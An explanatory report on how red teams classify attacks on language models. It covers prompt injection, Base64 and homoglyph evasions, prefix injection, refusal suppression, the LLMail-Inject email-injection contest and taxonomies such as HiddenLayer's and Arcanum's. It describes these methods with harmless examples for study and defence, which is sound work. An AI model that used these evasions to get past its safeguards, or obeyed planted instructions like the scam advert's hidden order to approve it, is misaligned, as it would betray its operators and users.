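# How LLM Red-Teaming Classifies Jailbreak Techniques, Attacker Intents, and Structural and Rendering Evasions

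## Jailbreaks, filters and the need to classify attacks

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to produce what its safety rules forbid. Developers look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its failures before others do. A red team soon has thousands of attacks on file and has to sort them. It can sort them by what the attacker wants, by how the prompt works on the model, or by how the prompt gets past the filters around the model. Existing classifications combine these criteria differently, so the same prompt can get unrelated labels in different catalogues.

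### Refusals, guardrails and injected instructions

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This stage, called pretraining, leaves it able to continue almost any text, including much that its developer doesn't want it to produce. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, and often on human judgments of which answer is better. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) outlines this sequence. Safety training is the part of this later training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. A refusal is ordinary model output. The model has learned that some version of "I can't help with that" is the likely continuation of certain requests, and a request that looks different enough from those may get a different continuation.

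A guardrail is a filter or classifier, separate from the model, that screens inputs or outputs. The simplest kind is a word list. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, tested one that removes terms such as "bomb" and "kill" before the model receives them. Such a filter would also remove "kill" from a harmless question about how to kill a frozen computer program, which would be a false positive. *SoK* also counts system messages, the standing instructions an operator gives the model, as guardrails. The narrower definition is more useful for classifying attacks because fooling a separate program is a different task from persuading the model. Trained classifiers can judge a whole request and not only its individual words, but someone still has to choose how cautious to make them. Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 to block some requests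 that are probably harmless, accepting more false positives in order to miss fewer harmful requests. It runs them alongside safety training, access controls and offline monitoring.

An attack on such a system has to get through every layer. A prompt can pass the input filter and still be refused by the model, or the model can comply and an output filter can block the answer. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, lists both the model's safety behaviour and its guardrails as things a jailbreak may defeat. It also includes tampering with the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which an attacker who can only send prompts cannot do.

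Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a web page about bread, and the page contains a line telling any AI reader to finish with the word "pineapple". If the summary ends in "pineapple", the injection worked, even though it broke no safety rule. This injection is indirect because the instruction came from a document rather than the user. Hong and colleagues attribute the weakness to models following instructions regardless of their source. A jailbreak doesn't depend on this weakness, since users can attempt one openly in a chat window. An attacker can also combine the two by planting a jailbreak in a web page.

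People use the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*, which introduces a scoring system for jailbreaks, treats them as synonyms. Keeping them separate seems better, and some testers already do. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists benchmarks for jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, and it measures prompt injection separately. On the injection test, attackers with 15 tries compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

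Red-teaming ranges from classroom exercises to automated search. Giarrusso and colleagues gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack an Italian model, with tasks such as making it reveal a hidden word, and collected 1,364 conversations to label. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research group FAR.AI, ran 1,000 attacks assembled at random and 500 assembled by experts. A red team should count both harmful answers and refusals of legitimate requests as failures, because otherwise a model that refused everything would score best. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, do this and score the request separately from the response.

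### One word, several readers

A person, a filter and a model can receive the same message in different forms. When the word "banana" appears on a screen, a person sees shapes drawn by a font. The computer stores the word as a sequence of numbers called code points, one per character, which are defined by a worldwide standard called Unicode. The code point for "b" is 98, for "a" 97 and for "n" 110. A simple filter for "banana" searches only for the sequence 98, 97, 110, 97, 110, 97.

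A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, and gives the model each token's number in that vocabulary rather than the shapes or the code points. A common word may be a single token, but the tokenizer usually splits an odd spelling into more and shorter ones. Different models have different tokenizers, which can split the same text in different places.

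Here is the word written in four ways. The Cyrillic alphabet has its own "a", code point 1072, which most fonts draw exactly like the Latin letter. Base64 reversibly rewrites every three bytes as four plain characters, so six letters become eight characters.

| How the word is written | What a person sees | Code points | Does a search for "banana" match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | banana | 98 97 110 97 110 97 | Yes |
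| With one Cyrillic letter | bаnana | 98 1072 110 97 110 97 | No |
| With dots between letters | b.a.n.a.n.a | 98 46 97 46 110 46 97 46 110 46 97 | No |
| In Base64 | YmFuYW5h | 89 109 70 117 89 87 53 104 | No |

A capable model can probably recover the fruit's name from all four versions, because its pretraining text included typos, foreign letters and encoded strings. The word filter catches only the plain spelling. The person can also read the dotted version, but can't tell that a letter is Cyrillic and can't read the Base64. Giarrusso and colleagues classify the Cyrillic substitution as "surface obfuscation" and the dots as "token splitting". Both labels describe how the text was changed, but whether the change hides anything depends on whether a model, a filter or a person is reading it.

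Smarter filters stop more of these attacks, but not all of them. A filter that is itself a language model also reads tokens, and may well understand the dotted text. But if it cannot decode Base64 and the model it protects can, the encoded request gets through. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) made this point in *Jailbroken*, and added that human labellers may struggle with encoded text as well. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

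### Two failure modes from 2023

That conclusion came out of a broader attempt to explain why safety training fails, and many later categories derive from that explanation. Wei and colleagues proposed two failure modes. In one, mismatched generalization, the model has abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. Pretraining includes a vast range of text, so a model can learn Base64 but never see, in safety training, a Base64 request it should refuse. It then follows such a request as it would any other.

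Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. Jailbreaks that exploit competing objectives use prompts that make these goals conflict. In prefix injection, for example, the attacker asks the model to begin its answer with a harmless, eager phrase. The model complies because training penalises refusing harmless instructions, and a refusal is then an unlikely continuation. In refusal suppression, the attacker tells the model not to use the normal wording of refusals.

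To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues attacked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 with 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming. An attack succeeded if the model gave an on-topic answer to the original request, whatever the answer's quality. Against GPT-4, prefix injection succeeded on 22% of requests, and replacing the eager opening with "Hello!" cut that to 6%. Refusal suppression succeeded on 25%, and a version with its rules inverted succeeded on none. These paired controls are the most convincing evidence in the paper, since each changes the element that is meant to matter and keeps the rest of the attack's form. The Base64 attack, an example of mismatched generalization, worked on GPT-4 34% of the time. On the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, it worked 3% of the time and gave an unclear outcome in 91% of cases. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the model's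 inability to follow Base64 instructions.

All three models are long obsolete, so the numbers are now only of historical interest. The explanation was never fully confirmed either. Wei and colleagues could not inspect how the companies had trained their models, and acknowledged that their confirmation was indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair a "prominent hypothesis" and the causes insufficiently understood, though it based its own categories on them.

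A single attack can also exploit both modes. Encoding both the request and the answer in Base64 succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 9% for encoding only the request and 6% for only the answer. Wei and colleagues suggest that the opening of the answer influences whether the model refuses. Prefix injection exploits the same effect, so even their standard example of mismatched generalization relies partly on the other mode. Their most effective attack on GPT-4 combined prefix injection, refusal suppression, Base64 and several formatting tricks, and succeeded 94% of the time. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that techniques a model resists individually can succeed in combination.

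Later authors kept the ideas but classified some attacks differently. Giarrusso and colleagues link their encoding and obfuscation family directly to mismatched generalization, a supposed gap in training. Wei and colleagues had also given "distractor" attacks, which put the harmful request among many unrelated ones, as an example of mismatched generalization. Giarrusso and colleagues put these same attacks under cognitive overload, a supposed effect on the model's attention.

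Wei and colleagues also argued that making models bigger would not fix either failure, and that jailbreaks may be inherent to how developers train models. Results from 2026 are relevant but don't settle the question. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas of misuse, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Their random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so a developer can block many known techniques. However, the tests did not include attacks that adapt to the target's responses. Fable 5, at least, also relies on layers of protection outside the model, which is roughly the remedy Wei and colleagues had in mind.

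### What a taxonomy is for

A taxonomy is a set of categories with rules for assigning items to them, and a red team needs one before its first test. Timm and colleagues list 67 building blocks for jailbreaks: 23 core strategies that can convey a request on their own, 21 additions such as a persona, 17 transformations such as encodings, and 6 fixed follow-up messages. Combining these under fairly strict rules yields more than 10<sup>8</sup> distinct attacks. A red team cannot run them all, so it has to sample, and without categories it cannot say what the sample covers.

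The choice of categories also determines what information a recorded finding contains. Many guardrails rely on labels for the type of harm, such as weapons or hate. Giarrusso and colleagues object that the harm in a long conversation may become explicit only near the end, so a harm label gives little information about the steps that led there. A label for the technique can apply from the first of those steps. Severity is rated separately. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks rates how much capability an attacker gains, how broad the gain is, how easily the attacker can use it, and how easy the technique is to discover. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a similar draft open for comment until December 21, 2026. Different techniques, such as role play and Base64, could get the same score on either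 scale.

Comparing tests also depends on shared categories. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, is meant to establish "a common language" for later standards to draw on. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) argue in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that existing catalogues of techniques lack clear rules for classifying an attack, so nobody can check one benchmark's claim of coverage against another's.

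Classifying attacks by technique also helps developers choose defences. In the 2023 tests, Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but for every request at least one of the other attacks succeeded. A single overall success rate would have hidden both results. Separate results for each technique show which defences worked and where more are needed. If an attack succeeded by getting past a filter, retraining the model may be the wrong fix.

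### Trees and facets

Most of these catalogues are trees, which divide a subject into branches and then into smaller branches. In a strict tree, each item has exactly one place. The clearest example is the taxonomy that Maple and colleagues use, which has four families, eight categories and seventeen "leaves". Each attack is assigned to one leaf by its dominant mechanism. MLCommons (2026), the consortium behind the benchmark, built this rule into the design so that the same prompt is always classified the same way. The rule also means that no attack is counted twice, the counts add up to the total, and a tester can draw evenly from each branch.

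A strict tree gives each attack only one label, so somebody has to decide which mechanism dominates. In a harmless exercise, for example, a chatbot has orders to keep the word "marmalade" secret. A tester plants a message in a web page that asks the chatbot to play a forgetful librarian and give the secret word in Base64. Whoever classifies this attack has to label it either role play or encoding, and the statistics won't show that it also used the other technique.

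A faceted scheme, an idea from library science, classifies every item on each of several independent dimensions. For the marmalade attack, the intent is to extract a secret, the technique is role play, the evasion is Base64, and the point of entry is a web page. If the tester sent the same message through the chat window instead, only the point of entry would change.

Real schemes often fall between the two. Hong and colleagues give each method every label that applies, because a single dominant label would hide combinations. Their scheme is therefore multi-label, which is looser than faceted, since one attack may take several labels from one list and none from another. Maple and colleagues are strict about leaves, but they also treat the type of harm and the type of attack as independent dimensions and test one against the other, so their scheme has two facets, one of which is a tree.

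Facets have drawbacks too. Four questions with ten possible answers each make 10,000 combinations, most of which will never contain enough attacks to give a meaningful success rate. Labellers also have to make four judgments per attack instead of the one a tree requires. The questions must be independent in practice, which is difficult for intent and evasion because some taxonomies list getting past a content filter as a goal in itself.

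## Attacker intent and the disputed case of content-filter bypass

Whether bypassing a content filter can be an attacker's intent depends on how intent is defined. Intent, which some taxonomies call the objective, is the result the attacker wants. *A Standardization Guide to Prompt Injection* (Saban, 2026), a taxonomy from the security company Lasso, similarly defines it as the desired outcome from the model. A technique only makes that outcome more likely. Saban adds that the same technique can serve different intents. For example, a history teacher and an attacker can both ask a chatbot to play Napoleon.

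### Intent, impact and harm category

Impact is the damage that follows if an attack succeeds, so a failed attack has an intent but no impact. Impact can also occur without malicious intent, as when someone pastes in a thousand-page file and runs up a large bill for the operator.

A harm category describes content, regardless of the user's intent. Microsoft's filtering service, Azure AI Content Safety, flags text and images in four categories, including "Hate and Fairness". A hateful slogan belongs in that category whether a propagandist wants to post it or a moderator wants to check that the filter catches it.

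In the marmalade exercise, the attacker intends to extract a secret word, and the impact is a loss of confidentiality. No harm category applies because the content is harmless. A filter that checks only for hateful or violent text would let the whole exchange through.

A blocked prompt is also poor evidence of malicious intent. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market* describes early 2025 tests in which researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks sent 1,000 harmless prompts to three commercial platforms, with every filter at its strictest setting. One platform's input filter blocked 131 of the prompts, 95 of which were maths questions. The other two blocked one and six.

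### HiddenLayer's old and new objectives

The Adversarial Prompt Engineering (APE) taxonomy, from the security company HiddenLayer, is unusually explicit in its attempt to separate intent from everything else. *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering* (Parker, Simpson and Lu, 2025) adapts a sequence that cybersecurity had borrowed from military doctrine. Prompts are the raw evidence, techniques are patterns that recur across prompts, and tactics are groups of techniques that exploit similar weaknesses. Objectives describe the attacker's intent and are separate from this sequence.

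The first version had a flat list of nine objectives. Lu (2026) concluded in *Updating HiddenLayer's APE Taxonomy* that the list mixed intents with impacts, types of failure and ways around a control. Lu's replacement, published in June 2026, sorts objectives by the damage they would do, using the traditional security categories of confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (the system does what it should) and availability (people can use it when they need it). Judging by their names, the old entries correspond to the new ones roughly as follows.

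| Objective in 2025 | Closest objectives in 2026 | Impact in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment bypass or jailbreak | None | None |
| Input or output filter evasion | None | None |
| Task redirection or hijacking | Task redirection; workflow manipulation | Integrity |
| Tool or agent exploitation | Unauthorised tool use; unauthorised state changes | Integrity |
| Toxic output | Content policy violation | Integrity |
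| Hallucination or confabulation | Hallucination or misinformation | Integrity |
| Context leakage | System prompt exposure; leakage of retrieved documents | Confidentiality |
| Data leakage | User data exfiltration; secrets leakage; training-data extraction | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service or resource exhaustion | Denial of service; latency inflation; denial of wallet; exhaustion of context, tokens or agent loops | Availability |

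Lu's full list has nine objectives under confidentiality, nine under integrity and four under availability. The finer divisions are useful where the objectives need different fixes. For example, the old list put denial of wallet, which means running up the operator's bill, in the same entry as crashing the service. A spending cap would limit the bill but might take the service offline.

Content policy violation is the only objective with subtypes, which include phishing and impersonation, offensive cyber assistance, self-harm facilitation and extremist content. Lu subdivides it because these are among the outputs that security teams watch most closely, and other objectives can get subtypes later if they prove too broad. Whether an output is a violation depends on the operator's policy, so help with hacking might violate a bank's policy but be routine at a security firm.

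Most of these subtypes are effectively harm categories. The label "extremist content" describes only the text, so an analyst can't tell from it whether the person who asked wanted to recruit, study recruitment or embarrass the company. The most detailed part of the new model therefore comes closest to recording content instead of intent.

### The argument that nobody can observe intent

HiddenLayer had a reason for keeping objectives outside the sequence of prompts, techniques and tactics. Put as premises and conclusions, it runs:

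1. An analyst can observe the prompt and what the system does in response.
2. An analyst can't observe what the attacker wants, unless the attacker says so.
3. The same technique can serve many different objectives.
4. So an objective is an interpretation of behaviour and not a feature of the prompt.
5. So analysts should label what they can see first, and infer an objective separately, when the context supports it.

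Parker and colleagues also note that harmless prompts can match a technique and that malicious ones may use no special technique. The presence or absence of a technique therefore does not establish the user's intent.

A contest organised mainly by Microsoft researchers gives the argument some support. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) had 839 participants plant instructions in an email so that an AI assistant reading the inbox would send a message its user had not asked for. In one successful entry, a harried colleague called Nate asks for a confirmation to be sent to a contact and promises pizza and beer in return. Plenty of office email looks like this, but Nate's email is an attack because his request was really addressed to the assistant, and the user had only asked for a summary or an answer to a question. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that detectors should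 look at whom an instruction addresses and whether the user wanted the proposed action, both of which are facts about context.

But the contest also includes a known intent, because the organisers assigned it. The objective was for the assistant to call its email tool with a particular address and a particular text, which at the hardest of the four levels had to include a confidential profit forecast from another email. This raises the question of whether intent still needs to be recorded separately when nobody has to infer it.

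Participants pursued the same goal in many ways. With help from the model GPT-5.4, Abdelnabi and colleagues sorted successful attacks from the second phase into 12 families, including faked authority, forged summaries, social pressure and obfuscation. A database therefore needs separate fields for objective and technique, even when the objective is certain. The third premise is enough to justify this without the second.

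The claim that intent is unobservable is instead a reason to record how the analyst knows the objective. HiddenLayer's *About the APE Taxonomy* explains that the company's red team uses impacts and objectives to define success before testing. Those objectives are chosen before the prompt is written, so they can't be inferred from it. An analyst who studies attacks on a live product uses the same labels for educated guesses. If a company pools both kinds of record, it needs a field that shows whether each objective was assigned or inferred.

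Even when an attacker's assigned goal is known, it isn't enough to tell whether a given message pursued that goal. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a language model judge whether each submission was an attack attempt. They checked 200 of its labels and agreed with 198. In the other two cases, the model missed attempts because they were so indirect.

Inferring intent from results is risky too. In the contest's main phase, about 7,200 submissions escaped detection and triggered the email tool. In some 1,100 of these, the assistant emailed the wrong address, and in another 3,100 it sent the wrong content to the right address. An analyst who inferred the goal only from the assistant's actions would have gotten its details wrong more than half the time.

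Lu's argument for the division requires techniques to be visible in the prompt, but the same update adds one that may not be. Lu defines this technique, pretexting, as using a fabricated scenario or justification to make a restricted request look legitimate, and gives the example of a person who claims to be running an internal safety evaluation. A real evaluator could send the same words, and only facts outside the prompt would show whether the claim was true. To make the label observable, HiddenLayer would have to apply it to any such justification, true or false.

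### What a bypass gets past

"Bypass" can mean getting past an external filter or overcoming the model's own tendency to refuse. Suppose the operator of the marmalade chatbot adds an input filter and an output filter that both block the word "marmalade". A tester who asks about "the orange preserve" gets past the input filter, but even if the model answers, the output filter blocks the word. Because the output filter checks only the answer, the tester has to change the answer's form, perhaps by asking for the word backwards.

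The early-2025 tests show how easily these layers can be confused. The three platforms' input filters blocked 65, 112 and 114 of 123 malicious prompts. Tested alone, the output filters blocked two, one and none, partly because the model had often already refused, leaving nothing harmful to block. A prompt that passed the output filter may therefore have produced only a refusal. But the output filters also missed some harmful answers.

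A tester can often tell whether the filter or the model acted. On Microsoft's service, a blocked prompt returns an HTTP 400 error and a filtered answer carries the marker "content_filter", while a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text. Databricks, which sells a platform for running AI applications, lets operators apply each guardrail to input or output, and offers separate guardrails for unsafe content and jailbreak attempts. The jailbreak guardrail comes closer to judging intent, because an attempt is deliberate.

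Whether a prompt passes a filter can also depend on the operator's settings. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, describes a service that scores inputs or answers for harmful content and leaves any action to the application. One operator may block a message that another sends to a human reviewer. A finding that a prompt "got past moderation" therefore means little without the settings used.

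### Goal or step?

Lu dropped filter evasion because attackers usually use it as a step toward another goal. Lu also dropped alignment bypass, because overcoming the model's refusals may be how an attacker steals data, obtains prohibited content or triggers a tool.

Other classifications treat bypass as a goal or a result in its own right. Saban names two primary intents, leaking the system prompt and jailbreaking, and defines jailbreaking as an objective focused on bypassing safety controls. Unit 42 lists "guardrail bypass" as one of four impacts. Its definition covers restrictions in the system prompt, in the model's training and in an input monitor, so it does not distinguish between a filter and a refusal. Unit 42 also says that a bypass allows attackers to generate toxic content or exploit plugin permissions, which makes bypass sound more like a means than an impact.

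NIST gives the most developed reason for including content-filter bypass. Three of the attacker objectives in its taxonomy have the same names as HiddenLayer's three impacts: privacy compromise, integrity violation and availability breakdown. The fourth, misuse enablement, covers attackers who deliberately circumvent the owner's restrictions on how a system is used. NIST argues that people often get around such restrictions in the same ways whatever misuse they have in mind, so a taxonomy needn't specify the misuse. This is a good reason to study those techniques together but a weak argument about intent, because it doesn't show that attackers want circumvention for its own sake.

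The contest results support Lu, at least for assistants protected by detectors. Of the roughly 180,000 main-phase submissions that escaped detection, 4% triggered the email tool, compared with 19% of the 183,000 that a detector caught. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between evading detection and achieving the attacker's goal.

Part of the gap may have more ordinary explanations. An email too vague to set off a detector may also be too vague to influence the assistant. Some parts of the contest used no detector, only a defence called spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. Submissions there had no detector to set off, and with longer inboxes almost none succeeded against one of the two models. Under any of these explanations, getting past the filter still fell far short of achieving the attacker's goal.

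Sometimes bypassing the filter is the attacker's final goal. A company may hire a red team only to test a filter, and the team then succeeds if the filter misclassifies a prompt, even if no model receives it. Unit 42 also found a scam advert with hidden text instructing AI reviewers to approve it, and lists bypassing AI content moderation among high-severity intents.

Most of HiddenLayer's remaining objectives are steps towards something else, just as a scammer seeks approval in order to get money. People seldom want a system prompt for its own sake; an obvious use for one is planning a better attack. Lu keeps system prompt exposure, so being a step towards something else shouldn't rule out filter evasion either.

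A better test is to identify the last result the attacker needs from the system under attack. Someone who wants a phishing email from a guarded chatbot still needs the email after the request passes the filter, so bypass is not the intent. Bypass is the intent for the scammer, who needs nothing more from the AI reviewer once it approves the advert, and for the hired red team, which needs only the wrong verdict.

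By this test, Lu is right about filters placed in front of something else, and the exceptions are systems whose whole job is to filter. Lu's "usually" allows for these exceptions, but the 2026 model has no obvious category for them. The advert could be classed as workflow manipulation. That category fits the hired red team less well, since the filter may not yet be part of any workflow.

### What the choice does to a findings report

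Treating bypass as the attacker's intent can greatly change the reported success rate. Of the contest's 371,000 main-phase submissions, nearly half escaped detection, but only about 3,000, less than 1%, also sent the right message to the right address. A report that counted every undetected email as a success would lead the operator to believe that almost half the attacks had worked. It also wouldn't show how serious the attacks were, because the same bypass could be used to steal a forecast or to produce a rude poem.

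Leaving bypass out altogether can hide a weak filter. In the early-2025 tests, one platform's input filter let through 58 of the 123 malicious prompts. If the model had refused all 58, a report that listed only harmful results would have contained no findings. The operator might then switch to a more compliant model and discover the filter's weakness only when harmful answers began to appear.

The label can also affect whether a submission gets paid. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026 and excluded general content-policy bypasses with no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. Getting a model to use rude language doesn't qualify, and a submission whose only stated objective was "filter bypass" probably wouldn't either. If the same technique let an outsider hijack a user's agent and extract sensitive data at least half the time, it would be in scope.

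OpenAI's private bounties for biological risks handle bypass more neatly, by making it a condition of success. For its ChatGPT agent, OpenAI asked for a single prompt that would get answers to ten safety questions from a clean chat. For GPT-5, it set the same task but added "without prompting moderation". A prompt that got all ten answers but set off moderation would have met the terms for ChatGPT agent and failed those for GPT-5, although the attacker's intent was the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the condition and cut the questions to five. OpenAI (2026) has since made the programme permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

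Any findings report could name the outcome sought, say whether it was assigned or inferred, and record separately what the input filter, the model and the output filter did. The contest's public dataset already does something similar, marking each stage that a submission cleared. From those markers, Abdelnabi and colleagues can extract 29,000 distinct prompts that triggered the tool, detected or not, which they recommend for training detectors. They can also extract the 3,000 that both triggered the tool and evaded the defences, which suit stress tests of new defences. A single success label would have merged the two sets or left one out.

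## Separating technique from intent, evasion and point of entry

A record of what the attacker wanted doesn't show what the attacker did to the prompt, which defence this was meant to defeat, or how the prompt reached the model. Some schemes put all of this on one list of techniques, while another has a separate list for each part. The choice limits which questions a team can later answer from its records.

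### An early pairing of techniques and intents

Several classifications from 2023 covered only techniques or only harms. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Naik and colleagues, 2023) covered both and treated them as independent.

Their five classes of technique follow the levels at which linguists describe language. Orthographic techniques change the script or encoding of the text, for example to Base64. Lexical techniques depend on particular words or strings. Morpho-syntactic techniques use sentence structure, such as an unfinished sentence that the model completes. Semantic techniques rely on the meaning of an instruction or of misleading examples, and pragmatic techniques rely on context, such as role play or pleading.

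The three intents are information leakage, misaligned content (such as abusive text) and performance degradation. Performance degradation means making a system worse at its job with no further aim. It includes "goal hijacking", in which the attacker gets an application to print a chosen phrase instead of doing its task.

Rao and colleagues used "jailbreak" much more broadly than this report does, counting even a user getting an English-to-Spanish translator to answer in Hindi. Their experiments therefore measured whether an application stayed on task. They assembled 55 jailbreaks for four tasks (translation, summarisation, code generation and detecting hate speech) and combined some of them with ordinary inputs, which gave about 3,700 test inputs per model. The models included OPT, BLOOM, FLAN-T5-XXL and several of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, all long obsolete. GPT-4 judged the outputs.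 The most successful attacks used an invented situation that seemed to justify the forbidden behaviour, followed by orthographic attacks. Performance degradation was the easiest intent to achieve against almost every model.

These rankings depend on unreliable judging. Simple programmed checks agreed with GPT-4 on only 61% of outputs, and some of the jailbreaks fooled GPT-4 itself. A manual check of 800 attacks on four models is more informative because the annotators recorded separately whether the model had abandoned its task and whether the attacker had got the intended result. OPT abandoned its task 58% of the time, but the attacker succeeded only 11% of the time. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 34% and 18%. Some of OPT's lapses may have been incompetence, but an attack can also have an effect the attacker didn't intend, as when an attempt to leak a prompt only stops the model from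 answering. Rao and colleagues therefore applied their three intent categories separately to the attacker's goal and to the result.

### From interviews to a bug bounty

In the two months after ChatGPT's release, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who were openly trying to break language models for *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023). Participants included Microsoft and Google employees and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm. Using grounded theory, which derives categories from the interviews rather than testing a hypothesis, they identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques in five groups. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* lists these groups as language, rhetorical, possible worlds, fictionalizing and stratagems.

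Inie and colleagues kept goals out of this list. They defined a goal as a future event that someone can work towards and measure. Some interviewees, for example, had set themselves games such as getting a model to explain how to raise the dead. A technique is something concrete to try in the conversation, while a strategy also involves knowing why and when to try it. Separating out the goals probably took some work, since the first round of tags on the transcripts included "strategy = goal" and "goal; getting around block".

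0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, based its *Jailbreak Taxonomy* on this study. The taxonomy has three nested levels: category, strategy and technique. For example, Base64 is one of 13 techniques in the strategy *Code and Encode*, which belongs to the category "Language". Another of the 13, "transformer translatable tokens", began as a tag on the interview transcripts.

0DIN allows a strategy to involve a specific goal. For example, "Stylizing", a strategy in 0DIN's *Language*, is partly a way of asking questions and partly an attempt to expose bias. Yet the taxonomy has no list of intents. 0DIN's *Research* describes a separate Social Impact Score, which rates how much harm an attack could do and helps determine the reward, but two attacks with quite different aims could get the same score.

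The titles of 0DIN's public disclosures sometimes include information that the taxonomy leaves out. "Mistral LeChat Data Exfiltration via Email Embedded Indirect Prompt Injection" gives the product, the result and the point of entry. Most of the other titles contain only the phrase "guardrail jailbreak" and the name of a tactic.

### Two lists or four

Saban's scheme for Lasso separates intents from techniques and classifies every change to the prompt as a technique. The techniques fall into nine families: overriding instructions, role play, false context, formatting tricks, mixing languages, social engineering, encoding, splitting up the message, and smuggling instructions into other material. A change that gets a prompt past a filter counts as a technique under Saban's definition because a blocked prompt can't achieve the intent.

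The Arcanum taxonomy, by Jason Haddix of Arcanum Information Security, has four lists. In Executive Offense's *The Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy 1.6.1*, Haddix defines intents as what the attacker wants, techniques as ways to manipulate the model, evasions as ways to get the prompt past filters, and inputs as the places where the prompt enters the system. Each of the 172 entries has a permanent code beginning with PIT-I, PIT-T, PIT-E or PIT-N, depending on the list. PIT-T-29, for instance, is Crescendo, in which the attacker starts with harmless questions and escalates in small steps. A tester can cite the code in a client's report, and the client can still look it up after Haddix adds or reorders entries.

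Haddix also tags entries by whether the attack can arrive directly, indirectly or both. The LOCAL flag marks attacks that require the model's weights or other internals, so a tester with only a chat window can skip them.

Separate lists are most useful if their labels are independent. One way to check is to change one fact about an attack, such as its point of entry, and see whether any other label changes.

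Some labels fail this check. Saban's "instruction smuggling" covers instructions hidden in material that a user asks the model to process, and the main example is an HTML page. If the tester typed the same instruction openly into the chat, the technique label would have to change too. Arcanum has the same problem, even though it has a list of inputs. One of its techniques, "tool-definition injection", means hiding instructions in the description of a tool, so the label describes both a place and a method. Executive Offense's *The Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy v1.5* also gave indirect injection through outside data as an example of a technique. The security company CrowdStrike gives injection methods their own codes, which begin with IM.

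The point of entry is worth keeping separate because it determines who can attack. Anyone can type into a public chat window, but fewer people can edit a company's internal documents. OWASP's *Prompt Injection Testing*, a procedure based on Arcanum's taxonomy, begins by identifying every path an attacker's text could take to the model, including chat, uploaded files and tool output.

### Labels for published methods

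Hong and colleagues classified attack methods from the research literature, so their categories have to cover more than the text of a prompt. Their taxonomy first divides methods by access. Black-box attacks use only the model's public interface, while white-box attacks need its weights or internal computations. The taxonomy then sorts the methods into seven groups, with 22 subcategories in all.

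Prompt modification is the group closest to what other schemes call technique. It includes obfuscating or encoding the prompt, substituting synonyms, splitting the prompt into harmless-looking parts, and hiding intent behind a story or an academic purpose. Other groups describe how the attacker found the prompt, for example with a genetic algorithm or another language model, which a log of the attack may not show. If a person and an attacking model wrote the same Base64 message, only the model's version would be labeled "LLM-generated".

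Hong and colleagues can give a method several labels, so they don't have to choose between these aspects. They list DRA, which conceals a request and has the model reconstruct it, under both decomposition and "behavior vulnerabilities".

Hong and colleagues put the weaknesses that attacks exploit in a separate taxonomy. This partly answers a complaint in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, by Zhou, Sun and Meng, that existing taxonomies focus on methods of manipulation and neglect the underlying mechanisms. Hong and colleagues caution that a label for a weakness doesn't prove that the weakness caused the failure. They list system prompt leakage as a weakness, but Saban treats it as an intent, so anyone who merges the two datasets has to decide whether the label means a flaw for the developer to fix or something the attacker wants to obtain.

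### Techniques against intents

When techniques and intents have separate lists, a team can make a matrix with techniques as rows and intents as columns. Each cell shows whether the team has tested that pairing and how often it worked. Separate totals for techniques and intents lack this detail. Rao and colleagues charted success by technique and by intent, but a reader can't tell from those charts whether orthographic attacks were better at leaking information or at degrading performance. The matrix would have been hard to fill in anyway, because five classes of technique, three intents and four tasks make 60 combinations, and they had 55 jailbreaks.

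An invented example shows how quickly the number of cells grows. A red team is testing a library's chatbot for four intents: printing a forbidden word, revealing the system prompt, running up the library's bill and cancelling someone's loans. With five techniques, that makes 20 cells. Adding three options for evasion (none, Base64 and split text) and three points of entry (the chat window, an uploaded document and a catalogue record) raises the total to 4 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 180 cells. At ten attempts per cell, the team would need 1,800 attempts, and a fourth option for evasion would add 600.

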